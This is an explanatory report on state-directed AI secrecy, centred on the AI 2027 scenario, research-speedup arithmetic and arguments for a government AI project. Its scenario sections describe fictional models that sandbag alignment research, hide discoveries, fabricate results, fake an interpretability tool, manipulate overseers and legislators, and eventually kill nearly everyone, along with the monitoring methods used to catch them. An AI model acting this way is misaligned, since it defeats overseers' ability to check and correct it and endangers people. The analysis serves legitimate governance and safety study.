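# Forecast scenarios of state-directed secrecy during an intelligence explosion

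## What state-directed secrecy means in an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each generation of models quickly builds a stronger one. Secrecy is state-directed when a government requires, requests or enforces the withholding of AI models or facts about them. Several published scenarios and essays combine the two. Usually, AI systems come to do most of the research at a leading American laboratory, the government oversees the laboratory or merges with it, and the public, the legislature and most scientists have no access to the strongest models.

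*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most concrete accounts of an intelligence explosion, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over its research. The arithmetic behind the story gives a fairly exact meaning to the idea that AI speeds up AI development.

### How AI systems speed up AI research

AI progress comes from using more computing power ("compute") to train and run models, and from finding better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, combines both into one measure called effective compute. It is how many times the older model's compute a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute to reach the same performance,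 effective compute has grown fourfold.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves vastly within months or a few years mainly because developers use their compute more efficiently. It focuses on software because a better algorithm can go into the next training run almost immediately, while better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity.

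They split algorithmic research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They expect AI to master the second part sooner, because there is plenty of code to learn from and it is easier to tell whether a program works than whether a research idea is good. Even if AI wrote and debugged experimental code about 100 times faster than people do, research as a whole would speed up far less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and argue about the results. If coding took up half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double the pace.

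Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a larger figure by considering how a laboratory would reorganise if coding were fast and inexpensive. It could put most of its compute into the most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste compute (1.2 to 2) and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). They apply a small discount because thousands of copies of one model share the same blind spots. The product is 5.8, and they settle on 5, which they say is a guess. Their estimates for later stages rely on informal surveys, including one with eight respondents and another with six.

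### The research progress multiplier

That figure of 5 is a research progress multiplier, which measures how many times as fast algorithmic progress is with AI help as with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a laboratory makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as in a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes into account time spent waiting for experiments. In *AI 2027* it is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September.

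The multiplier leaves out compute, so total progress speeds up by less. Counting in doublings makes this easy to see. Suppose that in a normal period algorithms and compute each contribute one doubling of effective compute, so that algorithms supply half of progress, which is roughly what the scenario assumes. Now let algorithms advance ten times faster while compute grows as before. The same period brings ten doublings from algorithms and one from compute, eleven where there would have been two. Total progress runs 5.5 times faster, which the scenario gives as about five. In one line:

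total speed-up = (share of algorithms × multiplier) + share of compute = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

With OpenBrain's early multiplier of 1.5, the same calculation gives 1.25, a gain of only 25%. The result also depends a good deal on the share of normal progress assumed to come from algorithms. If that share were 30%, a tenfold multiplier would yield 3.7.

A high multiplier can also exhaust the available gains quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the cost of training a model of a given quality has halved every year under human researchers, and that the multiplier then jumps to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expects several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while Erdil and Barnett doubt that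 the process would last beyond one. That paper's model gives only about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who published a revised model in December 2025.

Measured speedups are well below the scenario's figures for 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study in which METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Researchers had AI tools in both of the periods it compares, so it is not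 a multiplier in the sense above, but it is the closest thing to one that outsiders have for a working laboratory.

### Internal and external deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, including for further AI research. External deployment is release to customers, the public or outside partners. Every model starts out internal, and Stix and colleagues expect that some of the strongest may never be deployed externally. A company that uses a model for its own research gains a compounding advantage, and selling the model to competitors gives some of that advantage away.

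The wording of an agreement or law can decide who learns about a new model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, before deployment. The agreement covers only external deployment, so UK AISI isn't told about a model that OpenBrain uses internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 actual legal texts, both passed and proposed, from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public release, though someone would have to insist on that reading.

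Release matters because it lets people examine a model without the developer's permission. Customers can probe it, rivals can benchmark it, and security researchers can try to break its safeguards and report the result. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives an example. Before launching its Fable 5 model, Anthropic had the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. After the launch, somebody still showed the government a possible way round them. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and the government evidently did not, but they could only disagree about it because people outside the company had access to the model.

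Internal models do not get this treatment. Stix and colleagues consider it plausible that companies run them with incomplete guardrails and little scrutiny. They concede that there is no public evidence either way, which is a result of keeping the models internal.

### Who decides, what stays hidden, and from whom

"Secret" can describe very different arrangements, and three questions sort them.

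Sometimes a company decides on its own to restrict access to a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Selected partners got access for defensive work.

Sometimes a company acts at a government's request. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want this to become the long-term default. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which trusted partners were taking part, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful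 new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. If the government did approve them, OpenAI was no longer the only one choosing who saw the model.

Sometimes the government restricts access by contract or order. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. In *AI 2027*, a Defense Department contract requires OpenBrain's staff to have security clearances.

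The withheld information includes model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. They form a large file (about three terabytes in the scenario), which gives guards a specific thing to protect. A company can sell access to a model for years without handing over its weights. Algorithmic secrets are insights into how to train better models, and many are short enough to pass on in conversation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* records that Anthropic attributed the jump in ability behind Mythos Preview to human research but declined to publish the details because they were research-sensitive.

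A developer or a government can also hide that a model has a certain capability, how it did in tests, or that something went wrong with it, such as signs of misalignment (the pursuit of aims other than those its developers intended). Hiding test results can make a developer's conclusions harder to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version would have had much less evidence for questioning the company's assessment.

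A secret may be kept from foreign rivals, domestic competitors, the public, the legislature, allied governments or outside scientists, and hiding something from one of these groups usually hides it from others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to keep it from other AI developers. The redactions also kept it from scientists and legislators, though nobody intended that. In the scenario, knowledge of OpenBrain's second-generation agent is limited to a silo, the small group inside a project that is allowed to know its latest capabilities. The silo includes the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies who have been in the company for years. The agent is therefore secret from Congress and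 the British, but not from Beijing.

### Hard cases

Company secrecy does not become state-directed just because the government knows the secret. Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview, but officials knew a good deal about the model. Defense One (2026) reported briefings for senior officials across the US government, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments* added that the National Security Agency (NSA) had access. Neither account describes an official asking Anthropic to withhold the model.

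The secrecy was also limited. Anthropic announced the capability and published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. For software flaws that still needed fixing, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would let anyone confirm later that the company had already had the details. Outsiders could also test part of the claim. According to The Next Web, the security researcher Stanislav Fort showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

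A model can be on public sale while the government's tests of it are classified. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This is state-directed secrecy because the state does the classifying, but it covers only the test results and whatever threshold officials apply to them. Outsiders can run their own tests on a public model and may come close to the government's findings, but they cannot work out the threshold, so they cannot tell whether officials hold two companies to the same standard. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the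 Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration, presses this point and notes that officials reportedly finished the wider framework for such models in August 2026 and declined to publish it.

The same order invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. If a company accepts freely and then releases the model on schedule, the state has not directed any secrecy. Commentators disagree about whether companies can freely decline. One article in the legal publication Lawfare called this part of the order conspicuously hands-off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as an involuntary approval regime in all but name, and cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof. Another Lawfare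 article attributed the pressure to procurement, because companies do not want to lose the government as a customer.

The events of June support the sceptics only in part. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the order against it cannot have been a penalty for refusing early access. But cooperating beforehand did not protect it from a later order. The OpenAI case is better evidence, because a request alone was enough to change a launch.

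Letting officials use a model before the public also puts the public further behind as research speeds up. If algorithmic progress is 10 times as fast as the human-only rate, a 30-day delay covers progress that would take human researchers alone ten months. The public would then be using a model well behind the laboratory's internal one.

The remaining case is a project that is widely known but that few people can describe. OpenBrain in early 2027 is a famous company with popular products, but the public doesn't know what its newest agents can do. In January, OpenBrain chooses to hold back its second-generation agent, officially because the agent is dangerous but largely because the company wants it for research. In February, the government adds security requirements to its contract with the company, and after a theft by China it puts military and intelligence personnel on the security team.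 Some of the secrecy is now state-directed, but outsiders see no difference and may not know who decides.

### Forecasts, recommendations and planning exercises

Writing on this subject includes forecasts, recommendations and planning exercises, which call for different treatment. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, and events can prove it wrong. A recommendation is what its author thinks somebody ought to do. In a planning exercise, often a tabletop game, people play officials, executives and rival governments to see what they choose. This can reveal a conflict or an option that nobody had considered, but if players seize a laboratory in six games out of ten, that does not mean a real seizure has a 60% chance of happening.

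*AI 2027* is a forecast informed by about 25 tabletop exercises. Its authors aim for predictive accuracy and do not intend the scenario as a recommendation, including the more hopeful of its two endings. They present it as one of many possible futures. Even if each step is their best guess, a scenario with so many specific steps will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and they consider everything after 2026 much less well grounded than what comes before. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

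*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies check a model for scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) before using it internally, and share key facts about such models with selected government agencies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever a president restricts a model. Such proposals usually rest on a forecast. *AI Behind Closed Doors* assumes, for instance, that companies will release less and less of their best work. If that turns out to be wrong, its advice may still be sensible but will be much less urgent. Texts that both predict a government AI project and urge one need the most care, because an author who wants an outcome has an incentive to call it inevitable.

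## How the government joins the leading laboratory in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the secrecy begins as a business decision. *AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other American companies. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, a model that is especially good at AI research, and keeps it in-house while selling an older one. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several competitors have matched the older model. Plenty of companies with a better prototype would do the same, but OpenBrain's executives have also found a new justification for secrecy. Safety researchers had long worried that a company using models internally to automate AI research could move too fast for people to keep up and make it safe. The executives treat this danger as a reason to tell the public less.

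At this stage the government is only a customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts hiring OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research, under a contract that the company announces and then plays down. AI 2027 specifies a type of contract for concreteness, but expresses no confidence that it is the most likely one. The government later gains much of its control over OpenBrain by adding terms to this contract, and Congress never passes a law on the matter.

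| 2027 | Strongest model | Who knows about it | Who decides what |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | About 200 staff, 50 officials, Chinese spies | OpenBrain holds the model back |
| February | Agent-2 | The same circle, and China now has the weights | The President puts off nationalization and tightens security |
| May | Agent-3 | The President and advisers have seen an early version | The Defense Department contract makes clearances compulsory |
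| July | Agent-3 | The public gets only a weaker version, Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain releases the weaker version |
| August | Agent-3 | Close allies get limited access | The White House wiretaps staff and plans for emergencies |
| September | Agent-4 | The silo | OpenBrain's leaders keep using it despite warnings |
| October | Agent-4 | Everybody knows that it exists | A joint committee of company and government votes |

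### January to May: the company withholds, then the state joins

Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but nobody knows whether it would try. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model. AI 2027 puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in quotation marks and also gives more ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a good deal, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to sell it yet, and a delay of a few months between internal results and release is normal anyway.

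AI 2027 also specifies who is in the silo. Of the 200 members from OpenBrain, 140 work on making models more capable, ten on alignment and 15 on teams that prepare for dangerous abilities. The rest are executives and people who work on security, monitoring and control. The 50 officials come from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the federal cybersecurity agency and the US AI Safety Institute, which has five of the places. The institute is the government's testing body and has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). So about 30 of the 250 members mainly work on whether the model is safe, and all of them answer to the company or the administration.

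In February, OpenBrain voluntarily demonstrates Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the institute. It does so because the executive branch is the only body that could stop the company, and might find out anyway and be displeased. AI 2027 argues that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop it. The White House could also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps act to slow OpenBrain's competitors.

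In AI 2027, officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a cabinet member raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain. A staffer writes a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover. Advisers from the technology industry warn the President that a takeover would ruin a valuable company, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract. Then China steals Agent-2's weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

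OpenBrain has already been withholding its best model for weeks before any official makes a decision about secrecy. The company was mainly protecting a research advantage, and the government then tightens the secrecy to keep the weights from Beijing. The officials who join the company in February are there to prevent theft, so their involvement brings very little safety review.

Keeping models in-house also changes what OpenBrain's safety staff do. In spring the company has Agent-3, which writes code better and faster than any person. Customers will not get it for the foreseeable future, so the safety team puts less effort into preventing human misuse and concentrates on whether the model has goals of its own. That may be the right priority for an internal model, but the team can't determine whether Agent-3 has such goals. It fabricates fewer results as training continues, which could mean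 that it has become more honest or that it lies better. People need several days to check one day of its work.

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 and agree that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is probably close. They are in no hurry to see it released, since withholding it postpones any job losses. The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months, and most employees do. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing that the last group might become whistleblowers.

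Losing the purged staff does OpenBrain relatively little harm, because AI systems already do most of the work. A laboratory that depended on its scientists would have to tolerate more dissent. The purge fails in its main purpose, since one spy passes the clearance process and keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing. Britain still learns nothing, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only external deployment, and neither does the European Union, where OpenBrain has not released its best models.

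### July to October: a weaker model, a memo and a leak

In July the trailing American companies release models that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January. They see that they are losing and lobby for immediate regulation, but the President supports OpenBrain. The company responds by announcing that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of Agent-3.

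Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini one week before the public does. One of them trains it further on publicly available data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for making them. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain still releases the model without delay, reasoning that the weights stay on its own servers and that users can't talk the model out of its safeguards. The evaluator's test is the only outside test that AI 2027 describes between January and October, and it covers a model weaker than Agent-3.

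In August the White House accepts that AI systems are doing most of the research. It orders OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections, and it wiretaps the company's employees. These measures expose the last spy. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) receive useful information and limited access to Agent-3, mainly because Washington may soon need their goodwill. The administration also draws up emergency plans. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private production and contracts for national defence, to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. The Pentagon prepares plans to attack Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. China wants an arms control treaty, but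 its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

Agent-4 arrives in September, and it is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. It intends to build a successor that serves its own aims. The first clue comes when OpenBrain's monitoring systems add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies do better on some alignment research, which suggests that the undisturbed model had been holding back. Tools that scan the model's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to have them.

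Each of these findings has an innocent explanation, since the scanning tools produce false alarms and AI systems often behave strangely for harmless reasons. Researchers argue for concern in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the leading Chinese laboratory, DeepCent, is only two months behind. No outsider knows about the decision or has a say in it.

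In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public first hears of Agent-4, which has existed for about a month. OpenBrain's algorithms are advancing about 50 times faster than human researchers alone could advance them, so that month equals about four years of unaided algorithmic research, unless returns have already begun to diminish.

Congress reacts by sending subpoenas to officials, executives and members of the alignment team, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments discover that the models they had seen were obsolete. European leaders accuse the United States of creating rogue AI and hold summits demanding a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

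The White House responds by taking more control. Officials were already nervous about the speed of progress, and they worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. They amend the contract again to create an Oversight Committee, where several government employees sit with the company's leaders. They consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea after employees protest. Then they tell the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government now oversees it. Nobody from Congress, an allied government or an independent laboratory gets a seat. The leak showed that too few people had been able to check OpenBrain's judgement, but the committee adds only a few more, all from the executive branch, which already knew more than the rest of the government.

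### One vote, two endings

The scenario splits at the committee's first big decision, which is whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents call the evidence inconclusive and say that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes a compromise: extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed.

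| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| Agent-4 | Designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| New outside researchers | None | Several dozen, and later hundreds |
| Rival companies | Remain separate | Five leading rivals give up most of their computing power |
| First public release of superhuman AI | Agent-5, by mid-2028 | A smaller version of Safer-4, May 2028 |
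| Who holds power in the end | Misaligned AI systems, which kill nearly everyone in 2030 | A committee of executives and officials, at least for some time |

Both votes follow the same leak, subpoenas and foreign protests, and two members switching sides would turn one result into the other. AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. The pressure is no weaker in the race ending, but OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and its leaders convince themselves that they have dealt with the risk. In this scenario, a leak can expose a decision to the public and make caution possible, but insiders still decide and could choose either course.

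In the race ending, the people overseeing Agent-5 can't understand it, and it is better at office politics than any group of humans. It knows what sort of evidence would make the committee stop, and prevents that evidence from appearing. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results in every test and then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. In November, China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the President turns them down because America is winning.

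By December the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, but Agent-5 uses these conversations to trade favours and gain influence, which undermines their value as legislative scrutiny. In 2028 OpenBrain releases the model to the public and justifies the release with a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case correctly shows that Agent-5 will always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, but it doesn't show that the model's own intentions are safe. Sceptics object that superintelligent AI systems wrote the safety cases, and most people find the sceptics tiresome. Wide access does little good by this point, since nobody outside is clever enough to catch the model in a lie. Two years later, AI systems release biological weapons that kill almost everybody.

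In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they must write to each other in English, and it uses weaker models to read the messages. It also vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the silo, where only about ten people had at least a year's experience in alignment research. The newcomers multiply OpenBrain's expertise by five and make groupthink less likely.

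The enlarged team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from previous weeks and asks each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another, and the team learns that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read a neural network's inner workings and has been hiding its discoveries to use them on its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down as a result. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow. It speeds up algorithmic research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

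AI 2027 clearly treats outside researchers as valuable, but they are outsiders only in a limited sense, because OpenBrain chooses them, vets them and admits them to the project. They help the company find the truth, but the public still has to trust what the company says.

The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent, and the President looks for another advantage. In November 2027 he uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders accept token payments and do not sue, in return for places in the merged project. AI 2027 calls this a form of soft nationalization, in which the government gains control without taking ownership. It says earlier that resistance from the chief executives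 would be a huge political and legal nightmare, but here it assumes that they would rather join.

The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Its members distrust one another with some reason, because a few fantasise about taking over the world. Whoever controls superhuman AI could secretly train it to obey a small group. The committee therefore requires all its members to approve any change to the document that sets out the models' goals and rules. Every member can also read the logs of everybody else's conversations with the models. AI 2027 exempts consumers' conversations, but adds that this hardly matters because consumers do not yet have the most powerful models.

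These checks work reasonably well among insiders. As the 2028 election approaches, the committee gives both major parties the same access to AI campaign advice, partly because some members act from principle and partly because of an implicit threat that someone will go to the press. The public knows less. In May 2028 the President announces superhuman AI, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its best model, instructed to improve public opinion of AI. Nobody tells the public about the instructions. During the campaign, voters ask the Vice President who controls the AI systems, and he mentions a group of national security experts without giving details. When his opponent calls for Congress to have control, he answers that Congress would be too slow. Most voters accept this.

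Even in the ending where humanity survives, the public gets a weaker model with a hidden purpose, while the committee keeps the strongest models. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario, does not think this arrangement could last. It expects that the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use AI to end democracy, and it finds both outcomes plausible. In the hopeful version, a member warns Congress or the press about a plot, the committee splits, and control passes to a larger group. By 2030 the members probably know which outcome has occurred, even if outsiders do not.

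### How the authors wrote it, and what they doubt

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, from the first few months to an ending. They then discarded it and started again, several times. Besides the tabletop exercises, they received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and technical AI work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

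AI 2027's writers wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the committee's vote and wrote a second ending based on the most likely way humans might stay in control from there. The vote is 6–4 in both endings so that the two stories can share a starting point, not because the writers concluded that the committee was equally likely to go either way.

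AI 2027 acknowledges that AI might progress through the events of 2027 up to about five times faster or slower than it describes. After October, it guesses at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It considers the technical assumptions of the slowdown ending optimistic, and says that this ending depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. It favors the vote to slow down over a vote to race, but otherwise rejects many of the choices in both endings. Kokotajlo and his coauthors have made their recommendations elsewhere. He wrote a separate essay against developing superhuman systems in secret, and a 2026 proposal by the group would delay superintelligence until 2040.

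AI 2027 treats it as very plausible that OpenBrain would never catch a system like Agent-4, but gives this possibility too little attention. Without that discovery, there would be no memo, no leak and probably no committee in October, and the summer's secrecy would continue. Both endings depend on the discovery, so the public may well find out later than it does in the scenario.

### Objections to the politics

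Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario. Its politics rest on some debatable assumptions, two of which the AI Futures Project has since questioned. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts from the observation that by early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, with none dominant. In this variant, OpenBrain has two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind.

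In AI 2027, officials have one obvious company to work with, and its competitors are far enough behind to be bought out. If the lead were smaller, with three companies a month apart, the President would have to choose one of them or supervise all three, and employees at any of the three might leak. OpenBrain would also find it much harder to spend a month training a less capable model, as it does in the slowdown ending.

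In this variant, it is also unclear whether OpenBrain could simply switch Agent-4 off. By September Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily business, so it might well anticipate the vote. But the committee could decide without Agent-4 observing it, and a system trained mainly for AI research might be much worse at politics. If Agent-4 did swing the vote, the result would look a lot like the race ending.

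A commenter on the variant, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, objected to the assumption that the US government acts competently. The objection hardly fits most of 2027, when the government tightens security too late, misses a spy and drives out safety staff. It applies much better to November, when the administration merges six rival companies within weeks and nobody goes to court. Congress seems implausibly weak. It sends out subpoenas in October, but AI 2027 never reports what comes of them. Congress's only recorded achievement in the slowdown ending is a few payments to people who have lost their jobs. A hostile legislature with public support could surely do more, even if only by holding hearings.

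### The authors' forecasts since publication

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the group revised its median to a year and a half later, and for a while the scenario looked too fast to them.

In 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had been extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but admitted that nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder. So they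 added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system would be roughly good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

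Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. They take this to mean that AI help alone makes progress about 1.7 times faster, five months ahead of the scenario. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, the corresponding research progress multiplier is about 2.4:

0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7

In the scenario, that falls between the last version of Agent-1, which doubles the pace of algorithmic research, and Agent-2, which triples it.

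The estimate concerns one company and is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI were responsible for 80% of the gain, AI help would make progress only about 1.24 times faster. The scenario had already reached 1.25 in early 2026, so reality would be behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues, who published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, warn that their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

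Others changed their minds in the same month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected more reactions, including many from sceptics. He reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

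These forecasts concern the speed of research, and faster research would not speed up the political events in the story. Clearances would still take weeks, and congressional subpoenas probably longer. If AI development is five months ahead, officials and legislators have that much less time to find out what the leading laboratory has built.

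## Essays and reports that predict or urge a government AI project

In *AI 2027*, officials end up with a national AI project without ever planning one. Ten months before that scenario came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a more deliberate project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Others have since put forward their own versions, and they disagree about how much of the work a government should control and how much it should keep secret.

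### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, expects the United States to have some kind of government programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't lay the argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide military power. It will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a lead of a few months could settle a war.
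2. Private laboratories cannot protect it. Once stealing the weights becomes the top priority of Chinese intelligence, a company probably can't keep them safe without American intelligence agencies.
3. A private chain of command is unacceptable. When AI does most of a laboratory's work, its chief executive could stage a coup without even needing the staff to cooperate.
4. Startups will handle the dangers badly because competition pushes them to race, and regulation is too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.
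5. Officials will come to see all this around 2026 or 2027, after some frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories.
6. So the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, but most of his argument explains why a government should take charge of AI development, and governments often fail to do what they should. To show that the American government will act, he points to the spring of 2020, when officials went from playing down the coronavirus to shutting the country within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP. This is good evidence that Congress can spend quickly but weaker evidence that the government would take over AI development, since private companies made the vaccines. He also gives some evidence against his prediction. The government gave the physicist Enrico Fermi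 only $6,000 for early fission research, and for months an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable.

Towards the end he openly makes recommendations. If the project is coming anyway, he writes, an earlier start is better. He calls the project the only sane option and appeals to people who study American research institutions to work out how to run it well. Calling it inevitable also lets him avoid comparing it carefully with the alternatives, and he dismisses almost all other politicking over AI governance as a sideshow.

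Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in his forecast. By the time his essay was attracting attention, he had founded Situational Awareness LP, an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). He forecasts that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. Investing on the basis of this forecast suggests that he believes it, but he also gains if investors and officials come to believe it.

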